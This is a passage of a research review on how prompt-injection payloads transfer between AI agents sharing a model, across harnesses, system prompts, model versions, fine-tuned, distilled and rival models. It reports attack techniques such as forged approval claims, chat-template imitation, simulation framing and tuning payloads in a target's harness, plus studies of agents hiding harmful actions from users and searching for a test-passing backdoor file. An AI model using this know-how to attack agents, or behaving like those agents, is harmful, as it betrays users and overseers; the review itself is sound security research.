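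*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that only 0.8% of the variance in a score derived from models' internal activity was due to the model. Using unlimited test questions would have raised the score's reliability only from 0.018 to 0.021, while using unlimited wrappers (the text placed around the questions) would have raised it to 0.54.

Both papers compare models, whereas the attacker compares payloads on one model, so their figures can't be used for *α*, *β* and *γ*. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) divides the interaction variance by the sum of the interaction variance and the variance of the stable part. This ratio would suit the attacker's case if applied to payloads. A value near one would mean that a success rate mostly reflects a payload's fit with one context rather than the payload itself.

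To estimate that ratio, researchers would have to test each of many payloads several times in each of many agents with the same weights. They would also have to decide which agents to include. An average over ten similar email assistants would be weak evidence about purchasing agents, and nobody has a list of all the agents that might read a given web page.

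## Does a payload that works on one agent work on another built on the same model?

A payload that works on one agent sometimes works on another built on the same model, but the outcome depends heavily on how the two agents differ. Researchers don't seem to have tested many payloads across many agents with the same weights. Several teams have run mostly small tests that keep the model fixed and change one thing around it, such as the user's task, the route by which the payload arrives, the system prompt or the whole harness.

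### When nothing changes

A payload that worked once can fail the next time, even in an identical context, because the model's replies are partly random. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave an attacking model up to 15 attempts to make Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro break a rule in a simulated job, such as reviewing papers or assessing suppliers. They then replayed 62 successful sequences of attempts three times each against the same model in the same scenario.

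The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials, or 67%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 76%. The rate was 44% on Opus, 69% on GPT-5.4 and 74% on Gemini. Some sequences had probably succeeded by chance the first time, which would explain some of the failed replays.

A payload's success rate when repeated on the original agent is a better baseline for transfer than 100%. Suppose a payload that worked once on the calendar assistant works 40% of the time on the purchasing agent. If it would work only 67% of the time when repeated on the calendar assistant, changing agents lowers its success rate by 27 percentage points rather than 60.

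### A different task for the same model

In a small change, the user makes a new request, but the tools and the attacker's goal stay the same. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested this kind of change in *Learning to Inject* (2026) with AutoInject, an automated method that finds short strings that make injected instructions more effective. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 user tasks with simulated tools. The tasks are grouped into four suites for banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack.

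In the first test, the team used AutoInject to develop payloads against GPT-5-nano on five banking cases, then tried them on all 16 user tasks in the banking suite with a single attacker goal. For comparison, they ran payloads from RL-Hammer, an earlier automated method. With three repeats, AutoInject had 240 trials per model and RL-Hammer had 48.

The published results exclude GPT-5-nano because RL-Hammer had trained on most of the 16 tasks. On the four models they cover, AutoInject's success rate ranged from 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 45.0% on GPT-4o-mini. RL-Hammer's rates on those two models were 0% and 22.9%. The 45.0% rate suggests that a string can keep working across many different user requests on one model. But the test doesn't measure how well strings do this on the model they were developed against.

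The second test does include GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues reused the strings on eight new combinations of user task and attacker's goal, two from each suite. The strings worked in 10.0% of 120 trials. RL-Hammer's payloads worked in 25.0% of 24 trials, succeeding in every trial on the two banking combinations and in none on the six from other suites. RL-Hammer writes a new payload for each combination, so even new payloads failed outside the suite it had trained on.

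AutoInject's strings were developed against GPT-5-nano, which is harder to attack in general. They worked more often on some other models, succeeding in 48% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who finds a weakness in one agent may therefore succeed less often against another agent with the same weights than against an agent built on a model that is easier to attack.

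Eight combinations are a small sample, and they may have been unusually easy. Chen and colleagues also counted how many of the benchmark's 949 combinations each of the five strings that AutoInject produced most often worked on. On GPT-5-nano, each string worked on between two and six combinations, or less than 1%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five worked on 70 combinations, or 7%, while a fresh search for each combination succeeded on 58%.

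Part of that gap arises because each fresh search could make up to 260 queries. But one of the benchmark's hand-written templates, which states the attacker's goal in ordinary sentences, worked on 24% of combinations on the same model without any search. The strings consist mostly of unrelated words, and reordering their parts cut the count from 70 to 55. On this model at least, ordinary language carried over to new tasks better than a string that works for no obvious reason.

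### A contest on one model

An attacker can also reuse an approach and rewrite the words for each target. A contest in March and April 2026 provides evidence on this because all 22 teams had to use the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Jain and colleagues organised it at Lambda, a cloud-computing company, with the University of California, Berkeley. Teams built attacking and defending agents, which competed in 21 scenarios the teams had not seen before. The attacker saw every reply and could revise its text for up to ten rounds, while the defender started afresh each time. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 battles (about 20%), excluding those in which a defender's software failed.

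Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorts 1,433 successful attacks into ten groups by their rhetoric. Four of the groups, containing 664 of the attacks (46%), each worked in several scenarios and together covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. One approach, a false claim that someone had already approved the request, worked against both an agent that checked expenses and one that reordered industrial stock. Each of the other six groups worked mainly in a single scenario.

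These figures show that some approaches worked in more than one domain, but not how reliably. They include only successful attacks, so an approach that attackers tried everywhere would appear in many scenarios even if it usually failed. The attackers also rewrote their text for each scenario and adjusted it after each reply, so the figures don't apply to a fixed payload.

Lambda also found that about 9% of the successful attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes differing by only one word. Chance, rather than the wording, may explain many of these pairs. In the replay test, which used other models, a third of the trials failed even though the wording was unchanged.

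One team's attacker, designed to recognise the scenario and then use a payload builder specialised for it, fell by at least 13 ranks between the public practice scenarios and the unseen ones. Another team's attacker, which chose among general techniques according to the replies, rose by at least 13 ranks. Two teams are little evidence, but this is the result to expect if payloads fitted to one context lose more effectiveness when the context changes.

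### A different route into the context

The route by which a payload arrives can matter more than the user's task. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique code in each payload to track how far it travelled: whether an agent read it, saved it to memory, passed it to a second agent or acted on it. The agents had to summarise documents and email a report, and the payload told them to send a report to an outsider as well. These are the numbers of runs in which the attack succeeded, without any defence:

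| Route or type of payload | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already stored in the agent's memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 |
| Returned by a web or database tool | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 |
| Read by one agent and passed to another through memory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 |
| Told the agent to raise its own permissions first | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 |

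DeepSeek's rate went from 0% to 100% when the payload arrived from a tool instead of stored memory. The 0% rate held across three batches of runs over 17 days, so it wasn't a fluke of one session. But Wang used the least random setting and one type of task, so 24 runs are closer to repeats of one test than to 24 different tests. Other payloads might not show such a clean reversal.

Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts live tool results more than stored memories, but another part of the study makes this doubtful. When one agent summarised a PDF containing the payload and saved the summary to shared memory, a DeepSeek agent that read the memory obeyed the payload in all nine runs. The text around the payload, or the way the first agent rewrote it, may therefore matter more than whether the payload came from memory.

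Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, never carried out the attack in 164 runs. Only 40 of those runs tested the model writing a summary for another agent, and all 40 summaries left out the payload's code, so the next agent never received it. In a pilot with PDFs, Haiku received a summary that GPT-4o-mini had contaminated and carried out the attack in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to give a useful rate, but they show that the 164 earlier runs did not establish immunity.

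Because of such reversals, describing a weakness with one number for the whole model is misleading. Suppose half of the agents built on DeepSeek read a payload from stored memory and half from a tool, and they behave as in Wang's test. The average success rate is then 50%, but no agent has a rate near 50%. A tester would rank DeepSeek with Claude after using only the memory route, or with GPT-4o-mini after using only tools.

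A weakness that depends on the route can still affect many agents. Most agents that browse the web receive pages through a tool, so nearly all browsing agents on a model could share a weakness limited to tool results. The attacker then needs to test the model with tool results, because an ordinary chat could give the opposite answer.

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found smaller but more regular differences. They tested five models in OpenClaw, a personal assistant with access to a user's files and email, on 120 attack cases. For all five models, payloads worked most often in skill files, which hold instructions for how the agent should do its work, less often in emails, and least often in web pages. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rates were 55% for skill files, 45% for emails and 20% for web pages.

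The attacker's goal made an even larger difference on Sonnet 4.6. Attempts to make the model leak ordinary data succeeded 65% of the time, while attempts to make it forward credentials or destroy files never succeeded. A payload that works for one goal may therefore fail on the same agent if the attacker changes the goal.

Attacks that use a script should depend less on which model the agent uses than attacks written as text. The harness can run a script without the model evaluating its contents, so the attack doesn't rely on a response tendency. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) compared the two kinds of malicious skill in OpenClaw, installing the skill in every trial. Skills written as text achieved the attacker's goal in 3.3% of trials on Claude Opus, while skills containing a script did so in at least 77% on every model tested.

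### A different system prompt or history

A single sentence in the system prompt can change how a model behaves. In *Invitations to Search*, Mouzouni (2026) gave coding agents short programming tasks with a planted backdoor, a hidden file that made the test program report success. Every system prompt told the agent to respect all rules, and the versions differed by one sentence. Mouzouni recorded how often an agent issued a command that appeared to name the hidden file.

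The main experiment compared 36 sentences on four models, with 4,968 valid trials out of 7,400 attempted. According to the revised version of November 2026, only two of the 144 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, both on Claude Sonnet 4. Over three runs, a sentence suggesting that there might be hidden clues raised the rate from 0 of 150 trials to 59 (39%), and presenting the task as a hunt for a hidden flag raised it to 51 of 150 (34%).

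Inviting a search seems to matter more than mentioning a game. A sentence about a coding competition produced only 5 cases in 100 trials, while advice to check for hidden files, with no mention of a game, produced 20. GPT-4.1 never named the file in 2,250 trials.

These rates measure whether agents looked for the backdoor, and Mouzouni warns against reading them as rates of cheating. The hidden file existed in every task, so the test program always reported success, whether or not the agent relied on the file. Mouzouni later checked the code from 25 separately recorded runs and found all of it correct, including the code from the two runs that had triggered the detector.

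This experiment doesn't measure transfer directly, because no outsider planted a payload. It does show that a sentence chosen by an operator can take one model from never doing something to doing it in more than a third of trials. Most sentences, including those about authority and rewards, had no detectable effect on Claude. But with 50 trials per sentence, the experiment could easily miss a true rate of up to about 15%.

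Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it, then tested it against actual attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks that used forged reviewers' scores succeeded in 13 of 15 battles without the paragraph and in none with it. On Opus 4.6, attacks that sought a previous user's password succeeded in 12 of 15 battles without it and 10 of 15 with it. Two agents built on the same model could therefore be equally vulnerable to one payload but differ greatly in their vulnerability to another, depending on which tricks their system prompts mention.

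The history in an agent's context can raise or lower the success rate. When Jain and colleagues let some defenders remember the attacker's earlier attempts, the attacker's successes fell from 31 to 17 in 54 battles. Wei and colleagues found that longer conversations about ordinary work raised the rate. In eight cases, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 50% after 10 turns to 77.5% after 64. The longer conversations probably also contained more requests for documents in which the agent could leak something, so familiarity with the work may not explain the whole rise.

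Wei and colleagues also kept the payload the same but replaced coworkers' names in the agent's files with job titles, so the sender of the malicious email no longer matched any name in the files. In eight cases with five planted secrets each, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 secrets when the files contained names and 19 when they contained titles. Korgul and colleagues varied the payload instead, and found that tailoring it to the user's request made it more successful.

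### A different harness

Few researchers have run one model and one set of payloads in several complete harnesses. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives a reason to avoid commercial harnesses: they differ in their tools and in how they retry failed steps, and they change between releases, so nobody can reproduce a result after an update.

The clearest comparison comes from Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They asked coding agents to set up software projects whose documents led to unsafe packages. The agents caught an attack if they avoided it or warned about it before installing anything. Two Claude models ran in both Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, with identical project files. These are some of the results, as attacks caught:

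| What the project's files did | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named an untrusted package source on the same computer | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Named an untrusted source on an outside website | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Changed the installer's settings | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
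| Asked for a version with a known security flaw | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Suggested a wrong package in an error message | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Neither harness is safer in general. Sonnet 4.6 always caught the outside website in Copilot CLI and never in Claude Code, but it always caught the changed settings in Claude Code and never in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to different safeguards. Claude Code checks with the user before it runs a command, which may give the model a chance to act on its doubts, and Copilot CLI's instructions mention security. Bagmar and Saraf swapped whole harnesses, so their experiment can't confirm which component made the difference.

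The full set covers 13 types of attack on two models, which gives 26 comparisons between the two harnesses. In 17 of them, the harnesses' results were within 10 percentage points of each other, and the model caught either nearly all the attacks or none. In the other nine, the results differed by at least 20 points. The harness therefore seems to matter most for attacks that the model can catch but doesn't catch reliably.

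These counts also allow a rough estimate of how much of an attack's lead over the average attack persists in another harness. If results vary about equally in both harnesses, that share is approximately the correlation between the two sets of results, which across the 13 types is about 0.7 for Opus 4.8 and 0.4 for Sonnet 4.6. With so few types, the 95% intervals are very wide, at roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for Opus and −0.2 to 0.8 for Sonnet. The correlations would probably be lower for several wordings of one trick, which would differ far less than these attacks do.

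Wei and colleagues compared three harnesses with Sonnet 4.6:

| Harness | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

They emphasise that email overtook skill files in Nanobot. But with 40 cases per route, the standard error of the gap between two routes is about 11 points, so the change of order could be due to chance. The overall difference of 8.6 points between OpenClaw and Nanobot is also not much larger than its standard error of about 6 points. Web pages were the least effective route in all three harnesses, and that result looks more dependable.

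The contest on gpt-oss-20b tested many more harnesses, although its attackers adapted to each one. Attackers won 5.7% of battles against the strongest defending harness and 32.2% against the weakest. Excluding two harnesses that had many software failures narrows the gap from 26.5 to 23.7 points. The organisers' simple defender was weakest in nearly the same scenarios as the other 20 defenders were on average (rank correlation 0.95).

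That figure overstates what an attacker could learn from one harness about another, because averaging 20 defenders removes most of their individual quirks. Jain and colleagues also give a measure of agreement among all 21 defenders, Kendall's *W*, of 0.615. It implies an average rank correlation between two individual defenders of

(21 × 0.615 − 1) / 20 ≈ 0.60

An attacker who knew where one defender was weak could use that to predict, though imperfectly, where another was weak. Some of the agreement between defenders may also come from the scoring, since some scenarios had rules that were easier for an attacker to satisfy.

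*Beyond the Payload* tested attacks hidden in code repositories on four combinations of harness and model. In all four, attacks worked most often when the user asked the agent to run tests, and the user's phrasings ranked in a similar order from most to least risky. But success rates varied substantially between combinations. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested a Qwen model in three harnesses and found that harmful behaviour increased over successive steps in all of them, but by different amounts.

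Two papers report attacks that still worked after a change of harness. *SkillJect* (2026) tested malicious skill files with four models in Claude Code and then in OpenClaw, and the success rates closely matched. The attack clearly didn't depend on one harness, though this doesn't prove that the same files worked in both. *EVOMAL* (2026) studied agents that write new skills after reading examples, some of which an attacker had planted. It kept the model, the planted skills, the payload and 153 coding tasks the same across three harnesses, and the attack still worked. Both attacks use skills, which agents treat as instructions for their own work, so they may carry over more easily than attacks that use text on a web page.

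### Which changes preserve transfer

On this evidence, a payload is most likely to carry over when the second agent receives it by the same route, has similar tools and can do what the attacker wants, even if its user has asked for something different. A payload on a supplier's page that works on one purchasing agent is therefore a realistic threat to other purchasing agents on the same model. The calendar assistant is less likely to be affected, because its tools, the attacker's goal and probably the route are all different. RL-Hammer's payloads failed completely after a comparable change, from banking to other kinds of work, but that test covered only six combinations.

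The effects of changing the harness are harder to predict. A new harness tends not to change where the model is strongest and weakest, but it can reverse the result for attacks in between. System prompts seem to work similarly, in that most added sentences do little, but one that happens to address the attacker's trick can stop it entirely.

An attacker can remove some of this uncertainty by testing inside the target's harness instead of in a chat window. OpenClaw is open source, and anyone can install Claude Code or Copilot CLI, so an attacker can reproduce much of the context that users of these products share. The manufacturer's purchasing agent is harder to reproduce because its instructions and tools are private, but the attacker can still try payloads in several similar agents and keep only those that work in most of them.

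## Do weaknesses carry over to updated, fine-tuned, distilled and rival models?

The tests in the previous section kept the model's weights fixed and changed the system around them. A payload may also work against agents that run on a newer version of the model, a fine-tuned or distilled descendant, or another developer's model. Much of the evidence on these cases comes from jailbreaks, which may not transfer in the same way as injected instructions.

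### New versions of a model

The clearest comparison between versions comes from the public contest that CAISI described. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants in the contest made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid that from its user in its reply.

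After the contest, the team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 contest models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 13, and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest.

This comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were at most 369 of these, nine for each of 41 scenarios. Even if all of them worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other attacks must have worked on it about 36% of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro did resist the set better. About one in six attacks still worked on Gemini 3 Pro, although none had been written for it, and an attacker who adapted them might have done better.

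A version number doesn't show how closely two models are related. A developer may continue training the old weights or train a new model from scratch, and outsiders often can't tell which. The attacks that still worked on the newer version could have exploited a weakness inherited through the weights, or one that the same company's data and methods produced twice.

Other evidence on whether weaknesses carry over between versions is weaker. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated jailbreaking tool, says that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes. It didn't measure how often, and where an attack had to be changed, only the approach carried over, not the exact text.

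*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested jailbreaks on leading models in May 2026 and later repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol. Four older attacks failed against Sol on all 50 harmful requests in the test set. For two of them, a filter on OpenAI's service blocked the prompts before they reached the model, so those two results are not evidence about the model itself. The paper's own attack was much less effective than on the earlier models but still sometimes worked. The researchers had disclosed it to developers between the two tests, so OpenAI may have trained the model against it.

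A payload that sits on a web page for months will encounter updated, fine-tuned, distilled and rival models. The limited evidence resembles the KataGo case, where updates stopped particular attacks sooner than they removed the underlying weakness.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model might keep its parent's weaknesses. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* with eight open chat models, most with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of five ordinary datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics and programming. They then searched for texts that made a parent comply with 100 harmful requests, and tried the same texts on its five fine-tuned versions.

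These are average success rates on the descendants, over all eight families:

| How the attacker prepared the text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard search on the fine-tuned model itself | 50% |
| Same search on its parent | 22% |
| Similar search without using the parent | 13% |
| Search on the parent, designed for transfer | 76% |

With the standard search, a text developed on the parent was a little under half as successful as one developed on the descendant. The rate varied by family, from 9% for Llama 2 13B to 40% for Baichuan 2. Another search method, which produces more readable text, succeeded 60% of the time on average when run on the descendant and 37% when run on the parent, so it kept more of its effect. Similarly, in the AutoInject tests, ordinary sentences carried over to new tasks better than strings of unrelated words.

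Fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals, so some of these successes may not be due to inherited weaknesses. But a general weakening should help jailbreaks from any source, and Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks developed on a model's parent worked better than those developed on unrelated parents. They could also use the parent's internal activity to predict whether a jailbreak would survive fine-tuning, with about 75% accuracy in the Llama 2 7B family. Some weaknesses therefore seem to pass from parent to descendant.

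The attacker in these tests had white-box access to the parent, meaning it could read the parent's weights and internal activity. The search designed for transfer also used four other descendants of the same parent, which a real attacker would have to make. An attacker could do neither of these things when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service. The attacker could still look for weaknesses by querying the closed parent and test them on the customer's agent, but the 76% figure is a poor guide to how well that would work.

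### Models trained on another model's outputs

If the replies used for distillation include cases where the original model (the teacher) gave in to an urgent request, the new model (the student) may copy the behaviour, even if the two models started from unrelated weights.

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that doesn't show it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it write only sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal. They found this effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Removing every mention of a trait from the training data may therefore not stop the trait from spreading between models that share a base model.

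Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest when this set was moderate in size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the model's weights instead.

The transfer also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. A trait this sensitive to context would be hard for an attacker to rely on, since other people's agents have their own system prompts.

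The fragility may not be general. Nief and colleagues note that the original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but they couldn't examine those cases because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. In any case, subliminal learning shows that hidden traits such as a preference for wolves can pass between related models, but it isn't evidence that weaknesses to particular framings do, such as a tendency to obey officials or rush before a deadline.

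### Counting the attacks needed to break a group of models

If many models learn from one teacher, the same few attacks might come to work on all of them. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes a way to measure this. Take a pool of *M* models and suppose that an attacker wants to break at least a share 1 − *δ* of them. If *k* is the smallest number of different attacks that can do this between them, the pool's systemic adversarial robustness is

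SAR = *k* / *M*

A low value means a few attacks can break most of the pool. If no set of attacks can break the required share, the value is 1.

Suppose a pool has six models, A to F, and only three attacks work on any of them:

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

Attacks 2 and 3 together break all six models, so the pool's robustness is 2/6, or 0.33. If the attacker needs to break only four of the six, attack 1 is enough, and the robustness is 1/6, or 0.17.

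Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal the pool's robustness. If there are six attacks and exactly one of them works on each model, every model has an attack success rate of one in six. But the pool's robustness is 1 if each attack breaks a different model, because the attacker then needs all six, and 0.17 if the same attack breaks every model.

Finding the smallest set of attacks becomes extremely hard as the number of possible attacks grows, so the paper uses a shortcut that repeatedly picks the attack that breaks the most models not yet broken. In the example, the shortcut picks attack 1 first and then needs both of the others, so it gives 3/6 instead of 2/6. If each step finds the best attack available, the shortcut needs at most 1 + ln *τ* times the true minimum, where *τ* is the number of models to break, or about 2.8 times for six models. Real searches also miss attacks, and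 the paper explains that this error has no general limit. The published figures are therefore upper estimates of how many attacks an attacker needs.

One pool in the language-model experiments had eight models from five developers. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions trained further on outputs from Claude Opus. These are the average numbers of attacks needed per harmful request, over 100 requests:

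| Models the attacker must break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| At least 6 of 8 | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
| At least 4 of 8 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All 6 in a second pool | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs accounted for most of the fall in the pool of eight, but training on Claude's outputs accounted for nearly all of the fall in the pool of six. Neither teacher was consistently worse.

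The averages could fall even if the models shared no more weaknesses than before. When no set of attacks breaks all eight models, the request is counted as needing eight attacks, so the average would drop if training made just one resistant model breakable. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the attacker also needed fewer attacks to break six or four of the eight models, where one resistant model matters less.

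A general loss of robustness is harder to rule out. In a third pool of ten smaller models, systemic robustness fell by 15.0% while the average model's robustness fell by 5.3%. The paper treats the gap as a sign of shared vulnerability, but the two measures don't have to move in proportion. Suppose each attack breaks each model 20% of the time and the failures are unrelated, so breaking a given model takes five attacks on average. If the rate rises to 24%, that model's robustness falls by 5%, from 80% to 76%, but the average number of attacks needed falls by 17%, to about 4.2. A better test would train a second pool with a different teacher for each model and compare the two pools.

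An experiment with 20 handwritten-digit classifiers separates the two measures more clearly. After all 20 trained on images labelled by the same teacher, fewer attacks could break most of them, without a matching change in how easily each one failed. But the classifiers also all trained on the same 240,000 new images, so the shared images may have mattered as much as the shared teacher.

The language-model results have other limits. The main attacks were jailbreaks that needed white-box access, and the models were open and fairly small, with at most about 32 billion weights. The original models in the pool of six had no safety training, so their results give little evidence about how distillation changes a model that developers have already made safer. A further test with attacks that needed only the models' replies showed the same trend, but it covered far fewer requests, which the researchers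 chose separately for the original and distilled models.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the results either, because most of the students didn't share a base model with their teacher. If distillation did make their weaknesses more alike, it more likely did so because the students learned to imitate the teacher's visible answers.

### Rival models

In the public contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of attacks that included 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these 44 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

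Korgul and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with web agents, partly because some models fail more often than others. Dziemian and colleagues think attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But an attack that beats the most robust model is probably strong in general, so the result could occur without a specific weakness that all the models share.

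The 44% to 81% range is less certain than it looks. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, even if the attacks are independent. Participants could also adapt ideas that worked on one model for use on another, and an attack refined on weaker models before it beat Opus 4.5 would naturally work on those models again. Each rerun changed only the model, not the scenario. Agents that other developers build on rival models would usually have different tools and instructions too, which would probably lower the rates.

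Such attacks also take a lot of effort to find. At the contest's success rates, beating Opus 4.5 once took about 200 attempts on average, compared with about 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker interested only in Gemini agents would do better to work on Gemini directly. The extra effort makes more sense for a page that agents on many different models will read.

Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with very little rewriting. The largest group of nearly identical attacks, 63 in all, presented the agent's work as a simulation. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63, so they don't show that many people discovered the idea independently.

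Rival models can also share a weakness because their developers made similar design choices. Before a conversation reaches a model, software adds markers to show where the system prompt, each message and each tool result begins. The arrangement of these markers, called a chat template, differs between models. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured the effect of a payload that imitates a template.

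On the AgentDojo benchmark, plain payloads worked an average of 5% of the time on six open models. Payloads that imitated another model's template worked 9% of the time, and those that imitated the target's own template worked 32% of the time. Imitating another model's template worked better the more similar it was to the target's. On Qwen-3, the most similar foreign template worked 47% of the time and the least similar worked 19% of the time. An older version's template can also work against a newer version of the same model. Imitating Grok-2's template raised the success rate on Grok-3 from 8% to 37%, but had little effect on several unrelated models.

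Chang and colleagues compared only a few templates, and models with similar templates may be alike in other ways. Still, the results show that two models with different weights can share a weakness because their input formats are similar, and that an attacker may gain a lot by knowing exactly which model the target uses.

### Shared weak tasks and shared strategies

Several models may be vulnerable in the same situation even when each needs a different payload. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected tens of thousands of injections, mostly from real websites. They tested seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks, first with the original injection and then with versions that an automated attacker revised separately for each agent. The attacker had up to 64 attempts per task.

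| Model | Original text | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The success rates for the original texts apply most closely to an attacker who publishes a text and can't revise it. Those rates were low, although the writers may have been targeting older or different agents. The rates for the adapted texts apply to an attacker who can see how the target responds and try again. Part of the increase could come from having 64 attempts instead of one, and the results don't separate this from the effect of better wording.

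The attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, or 27.73%, but this figure doesn't measure transfer because the attacker developed a separate text for each agent. A task counts even if it took seven different texts, none of which would have worked on another agent. To measure transfer, the researchers would have to run the text that beat one agent unchanged on the other six.

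The overlap shows that the same tasks were hard for the agents to defend. If their failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 12% (the product of the seven adapted rates), less than half of what Chen and colleagues observed. The attacker beat Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, and on roughly 90% of those, every other agent failed too.

One reason is that some attacker goals were easier to achieve than others. On Sonnet 5, attempts to change an agent's answer succeeded 40.57% of the time, while attempts to make it take an action, such as altering a file, succeeded 7.90% of the time. Calculating the expected overlap separately for the two kinds of goal raises it to about 18%. The remaining gap could come from other features of the tasks, such as a payload's position on the page or how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's request. All of these could produce overlap even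 if the models shared no response tendency.

An attacker can also reuse a strategy without reusing the text of an earlier attack. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PIMiner, which records which strategies work and applies them to models it hasn't attacked before. It learned on four GPT and Claude models, then had up to ten attempts at each new case. On scenarios from the public contest, it succeeded in 76.2% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% on GPT-5.1, neither of which it had trained on. On Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in 4.8% of cases, or one out of 21.

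PIMiner also revised its text after each failure, so not all of this success came from what it had learned on other models. The best evidence for the strategies themselves comes from a separate test on GPT-4o-mini, which was also new to the system. When Wang and colleagues gave the saved strategies to an existing attack tool, its success rate rose from 14% to 52%. The test had only 21 cases, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the strategies clearly carried over to this model.

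An attacker still has to turn a transferable strategy into a specific text, and PIMiner used each reply to check whether its text had worked. Transferring a strategy is most useful against agents that the attacker can test repeatedly, and helps less when the attacker has to publish one page and wait for agents on unknown models to read it.

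## What happens when many agents on one model meet the same payload?

Suppose 1,000 agents on the same model all read the same payload, and payloads of this kind take over an agent 5% of the time on average. The expected number of agents taken over is 50, whether or not the agents tend to fail together. But if they do, a single payload may take over none of them or several hundred.

### How correlation changes the losses

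If the agents fail independently, the number a payload takes over has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so about 95% of payloads would take over between 36 and 64 agents.

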